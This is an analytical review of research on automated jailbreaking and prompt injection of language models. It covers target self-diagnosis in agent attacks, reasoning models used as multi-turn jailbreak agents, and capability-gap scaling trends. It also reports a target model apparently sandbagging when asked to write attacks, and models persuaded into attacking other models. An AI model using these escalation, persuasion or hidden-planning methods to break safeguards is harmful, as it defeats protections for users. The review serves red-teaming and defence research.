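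Both publications report 100% attack success on DeepSeek-R1, and Cisco put the cost of its whole assessment at under $50. These results show that R1 was easy to jailbreak, but they are much weaker evidence of how effective the attack method is. Neither publication gives a PAIR or TAP result on R1 for comparison, and even the stored TAP prompts in the study by Krishna and colleagues usually worked on R1. Cisco suggested that R1's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning, may have compromised its safety, but a developer that put little effort into safety training would get the same result.

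Another limitation is that none of the three surrogates writes a reasoning trace, so their losses measure how close a model is to complying immediately. o1-preview reasons before it answers, and the attack worked on it without measuring how a prompt affected that reasoning. This may be one reason the success rate stayed well below the rate on GPT-4o.

A developer attacking its own model does not need surrogate models. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an in-house OpenAI attacker that can call the target as a tool and get back its actions and token probabilities, along with comments from judge models.

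### Asking the target why an attack failed

In Adversarial Reasoning, the attacking side still has to work out what went wrong. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) uses a critic to diagnose the failure and a separate proposer to write the next attempt. In PAIR, the attacker does both.

They studied attacks on agents, where it can be hard to tell from outside why an attempt failed. Suppose an agent is filling in a paint catalogue and must never write "purple". An attacker hides an instruction to use the word in a supplier's file, and the agent leaves the cell blank. The agent may have noticed the instruction and ignored it, never opened the file, or tried to write the word but failed to save it. Each case calls for a different next attempt. The session that did the work has the evidence to tell which case occurred, but an outside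 critic has only what the program passes on.

Kang and colleagues compared three ways to assign the roles. Within each comparison, the target, critic and proposer were all the same model, so any difference came from what was in each session's context. The tasks came from DTAP-Bench, a set of simulated business applications covering telecoms, office workflows, customer records and code. An attack succeeded only if it changed the application in the intended way. The attacker either gave the agent a harmful instruction directly (direct misuse) or hid the instruction in material that the agent would read during a harmless task (prompt injection).

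| Critic | Proposer | Direct misuse | Prompt injection | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target's session | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target's session | Target's session | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

In the best arrangement, the program keeps the target's session open after a failed attack, asks the target what stopped the attack, and passes only that diagnosis to a separate attacker. It then resets the application and tries again.

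Having the target diagnose its own failures raised the attack success rate in all six combinations of attack type and agent software, but the gains varied. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 26.8% to 43.0% on prompt injection, but only from 42.5% to 43.5% on direct misuse.

To test what made the diagnosis useful, the researchers removed the target's reasoning from its session before asking it for a diagnosis. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the target, the success rate fell from 31% to 17% on prompt injection and from 42% to 25% on direct misuse. With GPT-5.1, it fell from 82% to 67% on prompt injection and from 71% to 65% on direct misuse. A model explains its actions better when it can see its earlier reasoning than when it has to infer its reasons from the actions.

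### Why the target writes poor attacks

When the target also had to write the next attempt, the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. Most of this rise came from one agent system, OpenClaw running GPT-5.1, whose rate rose from about zero to 84.0%. Gemini refused on 71% to 80% of tasks under every arrangement, so its refusals depended little on which model wrote the attack.

In OpenAI's own agent software, by contrast, GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of tasks, yet its success rate on direct misuse still dropped from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues describe this as consistent with sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability without openly refusing, but they do not claim to know its motive.

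The separate attacker keeps a history of all earlier attempts, while the target starts each attempt in a fresh session. Unless the program also gave the target that history, some of the weaker attacks may simply have resulted from not having it.

Kang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 on a selected subset of the tasks, and a self-diagnosing target paired with a separate attacker again did best in all four settings. But in three of the four, a target that did both jobs beat two separate sessions, although it had come last in the main results. The advantage of a separate attacker also shrank, from 17.0 points overall to between 2.4 and 10.6. The evidence that the target is a good critic is therefore more consistent than the evidence that it is a bad proposer.

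The paper doesn't give the number of tasks or the number of attempts allowed on each, so it is hard to tell how much of a 5.9-point gain could be due to chance. The biggest gain in any domain was on direct misuse in office workflows, from 44.4% to 66.7%. The detailed table for that domain has exactly the same figures as the telecoms table, so readers can't use it to check this result.

### Does this carry over to chat?

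Kang and colleagues' figures give some reason for doubt. Direct misuse is closer to an ordinary jailbreak than prompt injection is, and self-diagnosis added only 2.9 points for direct misuse, compared with 7.4 for prompt injection. A chatbot that refuses a question has no files to miss and no tools that can fail, so an outside critic has less to guess. However, removing Opus 4.7's reasoning hurt more on direct misuse than on prompt injection, which weakens the case for doubt.

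The finding about refusals probably carries over, at least when the attacker is a safety-trained model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* used the open model GLM-4.7-Flash both to revise instructions for red teamers and to write the attacks. Its reasoning was left on for revising the instructions but turned off for writing the attacks, because the model refused to write them with reasoning on. Many chat attacks avoid this problem by using an attacker with few safeguards, such as Mixtral.

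In *AutoRAN*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested more directly how much seeing the target's reasoning helps a chat attacker. Their attacker, a small open model with its refusals removed, had up to ten attempts at each request and could read whatever reasoning the target showed. They then repeated the attack with the reasoning hidden and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

| Benchmark | Target | Reasoning visible | Reasoning hidden |
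|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | o4-mini | 100% | 96% |
| AdvBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96% | 92% |
| StrongREJECT | o4-mini | 96.3% | 94.4% |
| StrongREJECT | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| HarmBench | o4-mini | 100% | 96% |
| HarmBench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 86% |

Hiding the reasoning lowered the success rate by only 2 to 6 points. The average number of queries per success rose slightly, for example from 1.60 to 1.82 for o4-mini on HarmBench.

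The attack was so strong without the target's reasoning trace that seeing the trace could add little. Against o4-mini on HarmBench, it succeeded on all 50 requests, 31 of them at the first attempt, before the attacker had seen any reasoning. In 14 of the 50 successes, the attacker used the trace to revise a prompt. With the trace hidden, the attack failed on only two requests, so the attacker evidently could succeed on most of those 14 without it.

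The high rates also depend on the judge. When Llama Guard checked the answers that the attacker had counted as successes on HarmBench, it marked 86% of o4-mini's as unsafe and 66% of Claude's. Access to the trace might have made more difference under a stricter judge, but Liang and colleagues report the hidden-trace results only with GPT-4o as the judge. OpenAI shows users a summary of the reasoning, so the o4-mini test probably measured the value of a summary and not of the full trace.

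The test in *AutoRAN* shows that its attack would have succeeded nearly as often without the target's visible reasoning trace. The abstract's description of visible reasoning as a critical weakness is therefore too strong a claim for this evidence. The trace could help an attacker much more against a target that usually resists, and testing such a target would be more informative for developers than these tests were.

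### Whether to show the trace

Reasoning traces themselves leak forbidden content, which Wu and colleagues measured directly. This is a better reason to hide them than the claim that they show attackers how a model decides. Krishna and colleagues repeated that claim from earlier work but called it anecdotal, and on the evidence so far it is a weak reason. Developers also have a commercial reason to hide traces. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) notes that traces help with monitoring and debugging, but that someone who collects enough of them may be able to transfer the model's abilities to another model. A developer can get most of the benefits by keeping the trace for its own monitors and withholding it from users.

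Kang and colleagues found a difference of 6 to 17 points when they took the reasoning away from the target itself, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of hiding a trace from users. A developer that only hides the trace from users leaves it available to the target, at least until the end of that turn. If the service keeps the reasoning for the next turn, an attacker may be able to ask the target why it refused and get a useful diagnosis without seeing the trace.

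Closing that route would mean deleting the reasoning between turns or training the model to say little about its refusals. Both would make things harder for honest users, because someone whose harmless question is refused needs to know what to change, just as the attacker does.

Other defences had far larger effects in Liang and colleagues' tests. A strict safety prompt, written with full knowledge of the attack, cut the attack's success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 96% to 8%, but raised refusals of harmless questions from 9.6% to 22.1%. Training the open model Qwen3-8B on examples of the attack cut the rate from 100% to 8% with little extra refusal. But attacks in four narrative styles left out of the training still succeeded between 86% and 92% of the time against a similarly trained version of the model.

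The developer should give its internal red team the model's reasoning traces and token probabilities, even if it hides them from customers. Otherwise the test results will partly reflect the testers' limited access as well as the model's resistance to attack.

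## Reasoning models as attackers (2025 to early 2026)

PAIR, TAP and Adversarial Reasoning mostly used attackers that would comply because they had few safeguards, but these models were much less capable than the best of their time. In 2025, two groups used more capable attackers. One group jailbroke its attackers first, and the other gave reasoning models a set of instructions and let them conduct the conversation on their own.

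### Jailbreaking the attacker first

In *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, Kritz, Robinson and colleagues (2025) turned safety-trained models into attackers. An experienced tester at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, persuaded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to knowingly help with jailbreaks. The researchers then put a record of that conversation at the start of every new session. The same record also turned Gemini 1.5 Pro and several other models into attackers.

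Each attacker received one of nine strategies that human testers had written and worked in cycles. In each cycle, it planned an attack, held a multi-turn conversation with the target, read a judge's report and reviewed what had gone wrong. After ten failed cycles, the program cleared these attempts from the attacker's history and gave it the next strategy.

Suppose the target must never write "purple". In its first cycle, the attacker might spend the whole conversation on military history without getting to medals, which could lead the target to name the Purple Heart. The judge would report that the target never came close to writing the word, and the attacker could bring up medals sooner in the next cycle.

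Kritz and colleagues tested two attackers on 200 requests from HarmBench. An attack counted only if a second judge, whose verdicts the attacker never saw, also marked it as a success.

| Target | Gemini 1.5 Pro attacking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet attacking | Success by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 91.0% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0% | 81.5% | 96.5% |
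| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 14.5% | 29.5% |

(The abstract swaps the two attackers' results on GPT-4o.) Human testers succeeded on 98% of the requests against GPT-4o. Each attacker came close to that rate, and the two together matched it. PAIR's rate on GPT-4o was 39%, a figure the researchers took from earlier work. But PAIR usually stops after 60 to 90 queries, while these attackers could run nine strategies for ten cycles each. That allows up to 270 messages with Gemini, which used three turns per conversation, and 540 with Claude, which used six.

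The attackers did much worse against better-defended targets. Scale AI acknowledges in its own summary that algorithmic attacks still did better against these targets, but adds that those attacks need access to the target's internals. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the two most successful attacks need only black-box access. Best-of-N, which tries a huge number of variations of a prompt, reached 78%, and Bijection, a prompting technique, reached 91%.

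In a preliminary test on 50 requests, GPT-4o was willing to attack but wrote poor attacks, at least with the instructions it was given. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept going back to refusing, while the October version cooperated and jailbroke GPT-4o on nearly all 50 requests.

None of these attackers was a reasoning model, but Kritz and colleagues later revised the paper to include some. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace, succeeded on 97.5% of requests against GPT-4o, where there was already little room for improvement. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on 60.5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 24% for the best attacker in the first version. Some of that increase could come from the scoring, because o3 was also the revision's final judge and so graded its own attacks. DeepSeek-R1, however, failed as an attacker.

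### Four reasoning models and nine targets

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, removed most of these components. Their attacker received its goal and instructions once, then talked to the target for ten turns without a judge's report, a second cycle or a program to change its strategy. Unlike the target of a PAIR attack, the target had the whole conversation in its context.

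In the purple example, the attacker might plan in its reasoning trace to start with American history, move on to the army, and ask for the name of a medal only near the end. It then sends the target a friendly question about George Washington. After each reply, the attacker can revise its plan in the trace, which the target does not receive.

The four attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. The nine targets were GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and Qwen3 30B. Grok 3 also wrote the 70 harmful requests, ten in each of seven categories, and the researchers checked them. Every attacker tried every request on every target, for a total of 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

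Three judges (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored every reply from 0 to 5, and the researchers averaged the scores. They reserved a 5 for instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. An average of 5 is a strict standard because it requires a 5 from all three judges. However, the judges could not check whether the instructions would work.

The researchers also scored 100 randomly chosen replies themselves and agreed closely with the judges. This agreement gives limited support to the study's main figures, which count only replies with the top score. Those made up between 2.3% and 7.9% of replies, depending on the category, so a random hundred would contain only a handful.

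As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues sent each request directly to each target, without an attacker. The average harm score across the targets was below 0.5. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most replies with the top harm score, 3 out of 70. Direct requests therefore rarely worked. But each target replied only once to a direct request, while in the main experiment it gave 40 replies per request, ten to each attacker, so the control doesn't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of more attempts.

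A 2025 preprint by Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver has the same title and main results. The journal version, which *Nature Communications* published in February 2026, adds the comparison with human scores, a non-reasoning attacker, a test of much shorter instructions and a test of a defence. The first three additions strongly affect what the study can claim.

### What 97.14% means

The abstract gives an overall jailbreak success rate of 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring reply from any of the nine targets at any point in the conversation, which allowed 36 conversations per request. The figure is therefore a form of ASR@N, the success rate when a behaviour counts as broken if any of $N$ attempts succeeds, with $N = 36$, rather than the chance that a single attack works.

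The difference can be very large. Suppose two attackers each try to get four banned colour words out of each of two targets. Each of the four attacker-target pairings succeeds on only one word, a different one for each pairing. Every pairing has a success rate of 25%, but the overall rate is 100% because each word was obtained in one of the pairings.

The rates for individual attackers have the same problem. DeepSeek-R1's 90% means that 63 of the 70 requests got a top score from at least one of the nine targets. The confidence intervals in the preprint confirm this. R1's 95% interval is 80.8% to 95.1%, exactly what the standard Wilson formula gives for 63 successes out of 70. If the researchers had counted R1's 630 conversations separately, the interval would have been about 87% to 92%.

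The rates for targets are pooled too, this time over the four attackers. Claude 4 Sonnet's 2.86% is 2 requests out of 70.

These pooled rates still give upper and lower bounds on how many individual conversations succeeded. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply on two requests, and four attackers tried each of them, so between 2 and 8 of its 280 conversations succeeded. Bounds for the other targets can be calculated the same way, with the further limit that an attacker cannot have succeeded on more requests against one target than across all nine combined.

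| Target | Requests with a top score from any attacker | Possible success rate of one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 of 70 (90%) | 23% to 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71.43%) | 18% to 57% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 of 70 (71.43%) | 18% to 57% |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 70 (61.43%) | 15% to 49% |
| o4-mini | 24 of 70 (34.29%) | 9% to 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 of 70 (32.86%) | 8% to 28% |
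| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 of 70 (2.86%) | 0.7% to 2.9% |

Across all 36 pairings, the average success rate per conversation must lie between about 10% and 45%, well below 97%. The upper limit assumes that Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick were no easier to jailbreak than Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the paper's ranking implies. Even a 10% rate would be a serious problem for a company with millions of users.

Although pooling makes the attacks look more reliable than they were, the strict scoring threshold understates how harmful the replies were. According to the preprint, the three stronger attackers often reached an average peak score above 4.5 against targets such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Many of the conversations that count as failures probably ended with a reply just short of a 5, which a more lenient judge would have counted as a success. When the researchers rescored one model's outputs on another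 study's scale, the share of top scores rose from 3.1% to 5.7%.

The 70 requests also differ a lot in seriousness. A few ask for things that hobby guides explain, but the overall rate counts them the same as requests about weapons.

### Attackers that stopped, persisted or gave themselves away

| Attacker | Requests with a top score from any target | Mean harm score of all replies | Refusals by the targets |
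|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90%) | 1.845 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87.14%) | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71.43%) | 1.704 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (12.86%) | 0.550 | 2,003 |

R1 succeeded on more requests than Grok 3 Mini but had a lower mean score because it usually stopped asking after a success. Sometimes it recognised the target's reply as harmful and began to refuse, citing safety, and sometimes it summarised what the target had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and asked nothing more. Both models did this despite instructions to keep asking. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more explanation and practical detail, and its scores stayed high or rose until the end.

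R1's late refusals show that its safety training still had some effect, but by then the target had already given the answer, and an attacker needs only one. A mean score over ten turns therefore measures persistence as much as skill. The number of requests on which the attack succeeded at least once is the better guide to whether one model can jailbreak another.

Qwen3 235B failed in a different way, often telling the target its plan although its instructions forbade this. In the purple example, it might have opened by saying it would start with American history so that the target would later name a certain medal. Revealing the plan helps the target identify what to refuse. Qwen3 also lost track of its role as attacker and began to prevent the jailbreak by steering the conversation back to safe topics. The targets refused in about 32% of their replies to Qwen3, compared with 13% for Gemini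 2.5 Flash.

### How autonomous the attackers were

The attackers were autonomous in the sense that no person or program intervened between the first message and the last. Hagendorff and colleagues also contrast their single set of instructions with the "complex scaffoldings" of earlier work. They removed much of this scaffolding, including the judge's feedback that PAIR, TAP and Kritz and colleagues' attackers all depended on.

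Much of the strategy was in the instructions, though. According to the preprint, they listed eight persuasion techniques, told the attacker to plan ahead and escalate gradually, and explained how to deal with refusals. Two of the eight share names with strategies that Scale AI's human testers wrote for Kritz and colleagues. The attackers mostly stuck to the list, using flattery or friendly rapport in about 85% of their messages and an educational or research pretext in 69%. The researchers saw "little additional creativity".

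In the journal version, Hagendorff and colleagues report that the attacker did not appear able to succeed when they cut its instructions to a brief order to jailbreak the target. They had refined the full instructions through extensive pretesting. The study therefore shows that a reasoning model can carry out a human plan of attack over ten turns without help, but not that it can come up with the plan.

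Kritz and colleagues got similar results with their own attackers. Models given all nine strategies to choose from did worse than models that worked through them one at a time. In the revised version, the human strategies made a significant difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attacks on o4-mini, which surprised the researchers.

Hagendorff and colleagues also claim that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. A skilled person has to write the attacking model's instructions, but only once. Anyone who has them can then use them on a new request by changing one line, so the reliance on instructions weakens the claim less than one might expect. The record of the tester's conversation in the study by Kritz and colleagues can be reused in the same way, so they kept it private.

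### Whether reasoning makes a better attacker

A reasoning model might succeed as an attacker because it reasons, because it has ten turns, or because it is more capable in general. Comparing it with the direct requests can't show which explanation is right, because those requests involved neither an attacker nor a conversation.

The non-reasoning attacker, DeepSeek-V3, is a much better control. Hagendorff and colleagues gave it the same instructions and had it attack the nine targets on ten randomly chosen requests. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as V3, so the two differ mainly in their later training. V3 also has weak safeguards, so the researchers expected it to accept the task.

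Only 4 of the 900 replies to V3 (0.4%) got the top score. This figure is not comparable with R1's 90%, which is a share of requests rather than replies. Measured by request, V3's success rate would be 10% if all four replies came on the same request and 40% if each came on a different one.

Comparing success rates per conversation is fairer. V3 succeeded in at most 4 of its 90 conversations (4.4%). R1 succeeded in at least 63 of its 630 (10%), and probably in many more, since its conversations reached an average peak score of 4.0. The mean harm score of all replies was 0.885 for V3 and 1.845 for R1. R1 was clearly the better attacker, although the test used only ten requests.

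Advanced reasoning doesn't seem to be necessary for a high success rate, although Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that it is. In the study by Kritz and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet jailbroke GPT-4o on more than 90% of requests without it. Reasoning is not enough either, because Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model and its mean score of 0.550 was lower than V3's.

These two models could plan without the target seeing, while V3 apparently could not. Kritz and colleagues gave their attackers a separate planning stage before each conversation. V3 received instructions designed for models with a hidden reasoning trace, so any planning it wrote down would have gone to the target. Qwen3 had a hidden trace but revealed its plans anyway. PAIR's note on what to improve, which the target never receives, serves the same purpose on a small scale, and PAIR did worse without it.

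On this view, a reasoning model is convenient for an attacker because it plans in private by default, and a program can give other models the same advantage. Hagendorff and colleagues partly agree, since they attribute the attackers' success to planning on "scratchpads hidden from target models". One test would be to give V3 a private planning step and measure how much of its gap to R1 disappears. Another would be to switch off reasoning in a model that can run with or without it.

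The format of the attack also matters. R1 was the best of the four attackers in ten-turn conversations, but it failed in the workflow of Kritz and colleagues. Sabbaghi and colleagues used it as the attacker in PAIR and found no advantage against o1-preview. PAIR's attacks are single-turn, so a plan that unfolds over several messages is useless there. Reasoning may help mainly when the attacker has several turns to plan for, but this remains a guess because none of these studies varied reasoning and format separately.

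The revised study by Kritz and colleagues comes closest to a broad comparison, because it ran reasoning and non-reasoning attackers through the same workflow. Two reasoning models were the most successful attackers against o4-mini, with o3 first and Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind, but both are newer than most of the attackers that answer directly. The attackers also used different numbers of turns per conversation: o3 used two, while GPT-4.1, a newer model that answers directly, used six. So although the comparison shows that the best attackers of spring 2025 were reasoning models, it doesn't establish that reasoning was the cause of their success.

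### The alignment regression claim

Hagendorff and colleagues call their broader conclusion alignment regression. In the preprint, they warned that each generation of reasoning models could erode the safety of earlier models that do not reason. In the journal version, they argue more generally that more capable models are better at undermining the safeguards of earlier, less capable ones, so progress may weaken alignment across models as a whole.

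The well-supported part of this is that an older model's safeguards stay the same while the models available to attack it improve. A developer that tested GPT-4o in 2024 against the attackers available then could not rely on the results a year later.

But the experiment compares four attackers from roughly the same period, not successive generations, and one of the four hardly worked. To test the claim, researchers would need to run older and newer attackers against the same targets. A later study of more than 600 attacker-target pairs comes much closer to this. Researchers would also need to measure whether newer targets are harder to break, because models as a group become less safe only if attacks improve faster than defences.

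The study's results are mixed on that second point. Claude 4 Sonnet, one of the newest targets, refused in half of its replies and gave top-scoring answers on only two requests. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model without reasoning, resisted better than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, both from 2025. The developer's safety work seems to have mattered more than the model's generation. Studies also disagree about whether reasoning makes a target safer. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) cites findings on both sides and suggests that studies reporting less safety often used attacks designed for reasoning models.

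A simple defence also worked well. Hagendorff and colleagues ended every message to the target with a fixed instruction to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for something harmful or escalated towards it. With R1 as the attacker and ten randomly chosen requests, 5 of 900 replies got the top score, and the mean harm score was 0.855, compared with 1.844 in the main experiment. The instruction made R1 about as ineffective as V3 had been against undefended targets.

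The researchers did not measure how many harmless questions the defended models refused. The models may have refused many, as happened with the strict safety prompt that Liang and colleagues tested. Five of the 900 replies still received the top score, so up to half of the ten requests could have succeeded at least once, which is how the pooled measure that gives 97.14% counts success.

Hagendorff and colleagues also want developers to train models not to act as jailbreak agents. The other study provides some evidence of regression on this point. Between June and October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from refusing to attack other models to doing so readily once a tester had prepared it through conversation.

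This was not clearly a failure. Kritz and colleagues point out that their attackers correctly believed they were helping with safety research. The researchers worry more about how far such an attacker would go, for example when testing a target that could run code or use the internet. A developer that trained its models to refuse all such work would make misuse harder but leave its own testers with the weaker attackers that PAIR and TAP had to use.

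## How the capability gap between attacker and target predicts success (2025 to 2026)

Hagendorff and colleagues tested only four attackers, too few to show whether stronger models erode the safeguards of weaker ones. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested over 600 attacker-target pairs, with 29 targets ranging from Llama-2-7B to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It examined what happens to red teaming once the target is more capable than whoever is testing it.

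*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (May 2025) covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs. Its February 2026 revision replaced "laws" with "trends" in the title, which is the better word because the pattern has some large exceptions.

### Separating skill from willingness

A capable attacker model can score badly because it refuses the task, which may be why Vicuna beat the stronger GPT-3.5 as PAIR's attacker. Panfilov and colleagues removed their attackers' refusals before the experiment, so unwillingness would not be mistaken for a lack of ability.

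The attackers used PAIR, TAP, the multi-turn attack Crescendo, and PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts), in which the attacker rewrites a request using techniques from a list of ways people persuade each other. All four methods resemble what a human tester does, which matters because Panfilov and colleagues also draw conclusions about people.

The main measure is ASR@25, the attack success rate when each request allows 25 attempts. HarmBench's classifier made the final decision on whether an attack succeeded. This was a reasonable choice, because *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* ran the common judges on the same data and found HarmBench's among the strong performers, although a judge called JADES did best.

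### Measuring the gap

Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in subjects from physics to psychology. Subtracting one score from another would be misleading. A model that improves from 90% to 95% has halved its errors, while one that improves from 50% to 55% has removed only a tenth of them. The researchers therefore converted each score $x$ to its log-odds, or logit:

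$$\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

If the attacker scores $a$ and the target scores $t$, the capability gap is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{logit}(a) - \mathrm{logit}(t).$$

A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. For each target, they then fitted a straight line to the results of all its attackers:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\Delta + b.$$

The intercept $b$ gives the success rate when the attacker and target are equally capable, and the slope $k$ determines how quickly the rate changes as the gap widens.

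For the target Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba that scored 0.63, the paper's appendix gives a fitted line with $k = 2.05$ and $b = 2.83$. An attacker that scored 0.46 has a logit of −0.16 and the target has a logit of 0.53, so the gap is −0.69. The line gives log-odds of $2.05 \times (-0.69) + 2.83 \approx 1.4$, which is a success rate of 80%. The same calculation for two other attackers shows how the success rate changes with the gap.

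| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Gap to Qwen2.5-72B | Predicted ASR@25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | −0.04 | 94% |
| 0.46 | −0.69 | 80% |
| 0.21 | −1.86 | 27% |

This illustrates two of the paper's three main findings, that more capable models are better attackers and that success drops sharply once the target is much more capable than the attacker. The drop is gradual at first, so an attacker can be noticeably weaker than Qwen2.5-72B and still jailbreak it on most requests.

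### The median line

Panfilov and colleagues also report median parameters across the targets, $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$. If this $b$ is an intercept, as in the formula above, an attacker would succeed on only 31% of requests against a target of equal capability.

That can't be right if the fits for individual targets are. Most of those have positive intercepts, with a median of about 1.2 in the first version's fits when four unusual Llama models are left aside. The numbers agree much better if −0.79 is the gap at which half of the requests succeed. The line is then

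$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = 1.73\,(\Delta + 0.79),$$

which has an intercept of 1.37 and predicts that an attacker will succeed on 80% of requests against its equal. The calculations below use this version, because it matches the individual fits.

The line predicts that a developer reusing the same attacker every year will see attacks succeed less often as its targets become more capable, even if it does no new safety work. For example, if the attacker scores 0.62 and the target's score rises from 0.63 last year to 0.80 this year, the predicted success rate falls from 78% to 45%. If an outside attacker switches to a newer model that keeps pace with the target, the gap and the predicted rate stay the same.

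For the same reason, Panfilov and colleagues warn that better open models increase the risk to systems already in use. This is the well-supported half of Hagendorff and colleagues' claim. Panfilov and colleagues provide much stronger evidence for it because they tested many attackers of different strengths against the same targets.

### Does the target's capability matter?

The evidence about the target is weaker than the word "gap" suggests. For any one target, $t$ is a constant, and the fitted line can be rewritten as

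$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\mathrm{logit}(a) + \big(b - k\,\mathrm{logit}(t)\big).$$

The second term, the target's capability score, is the same for every attacker. A good fit therefore shows that the attacker's capability matters, but the fit would be just as good with the wrong score for the target. Only a comparison between targets can show whether more capable models are harder to break, but targets also differ in their safety training.

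Targets have different lines, so predicted success depends on more than the gap. Llama-2-7B, which scored 0.21, has $k = 1.18$ and $b = -4.15$. An attacker that scored 0.62 is far more capable than Llama-2-7B, but its predicted success rate against that target is 12%, compared with 94% against Qwen2.5-72B. To reach 50%, an attacker would need a score of about 0.30 against Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 against Llama-2-7B, although the second figure is extrapolated well beyond the scores of the attackers in this example.

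Early Llama models were the clear outliers in the study, probably because Meta trained them to refuse readily. Such training makes a model hard to jailbreak but also annoying to use. Still, these models show that a developer's choices can outweigh a very large capability gap.

Either capability or safety work could explain the overall trend among the other targets, since newer models tend to score higher on MMLU-Pro and to have had more safety work. HarmBench found that robustness did not depend on model size, which is some evidence against capability as the cause, though size and capability are different things. Comparing large and small models from a single family would help to separate the two explanations, since a developer usually gives the whole family similar safety training.

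### Closed and reasoning targets

The line fits reasoning targets poorly. For o3, it explained only 29% of the variation in success between attackers ($R^2 = 0.29$). An attacker's capability is therefore a much weaker predictor of its success against o3 than the Qwen2.5-72B example suggests.

One possible reason is that most attackers were too far behind o3 to succeed often, so a few lucky successes have a big effect on the fit. Another is that o3 reasons about a request before answering, and whether this reveals an attack may have little to do with the attacker's exam score. The fit alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

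The researchers also tested the open models without letting them write out their reasoning, but took the closed models' capability scores from the benchmarking site vals.ai or from the developers' own reports, which usually allow it. If reasoning raised a closed model's score from 0.63 to 0.71, its logit would rise by 0.36, and every attacker would appear further behind the target than it was. With a slope of 1.73, this would raise the fitted intercept by about 0.6 and make the target look easier to break, for its capability, than it is. This would not affect $R^2$, so it can't explain the poor fit for o3, but it does make comparisons between open and closed targets unreliable.

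### Social science scores and persuasion

The third main finding is that an attacker's success rate correlates with its scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that jailbreaking depends on persuasion, and want developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

The idea fits how attackers behaved in other studies. Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers relied mainly on flattery, rapport and educational pretexts. PAP uses only persuasion, and two of the other three methods, PAIR and TAP, encourage a good deal of it.

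The correlation between psychology scores and attack success is weak evidence that persuasive skill makes a model a better attacker. Models that do well in psychology usually do well in chemistry too, so nearly any subject will correlate with attack success to some extent. Multiple-choice questions about persuasion also test whether a model knows the theory, not whether it can persuade someone. A stronger test would train an attacker in persuasion without improving its other scores and measure whether it jailbroke more targets. Until someone runs that test, developers would do better to measure persuasion directly than to rely on a psychology exam.

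### A better judge picks better prompts

Panfilov and colleagues also tested how much an attack depends on the judge that scores each attempt during the search. A better judge raised ASR@1, the success rate when the program submits only the judge's highest-rated prompt, but did not raise ASR@25.

If the target must never write "purple" and three of an attacker's 25 prompts get it to do so, a judge that chose at random would pick a working prompt 12% of the time, and a perfect judge would always pick one. The best-of-25 result is a success in both cases, because the working prompts exist whether or not the judge can identify them. Better scores from the judge could raise ASR@25 only if they helped the attacker write prompts it would not otherwise have written, and apparently they didn't.

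TAP's results were an early sign of this, because it did about as well with a yes-or-no judge as with a ten-point scale. TAP collapsed with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator because the judge's errors ended the search early, so that failure isn't a counterexample. Sabbaghi and colleagues had success ranking prompts by loss, but a judge can't read the loss from the text, so their finding is also consistent with the result.

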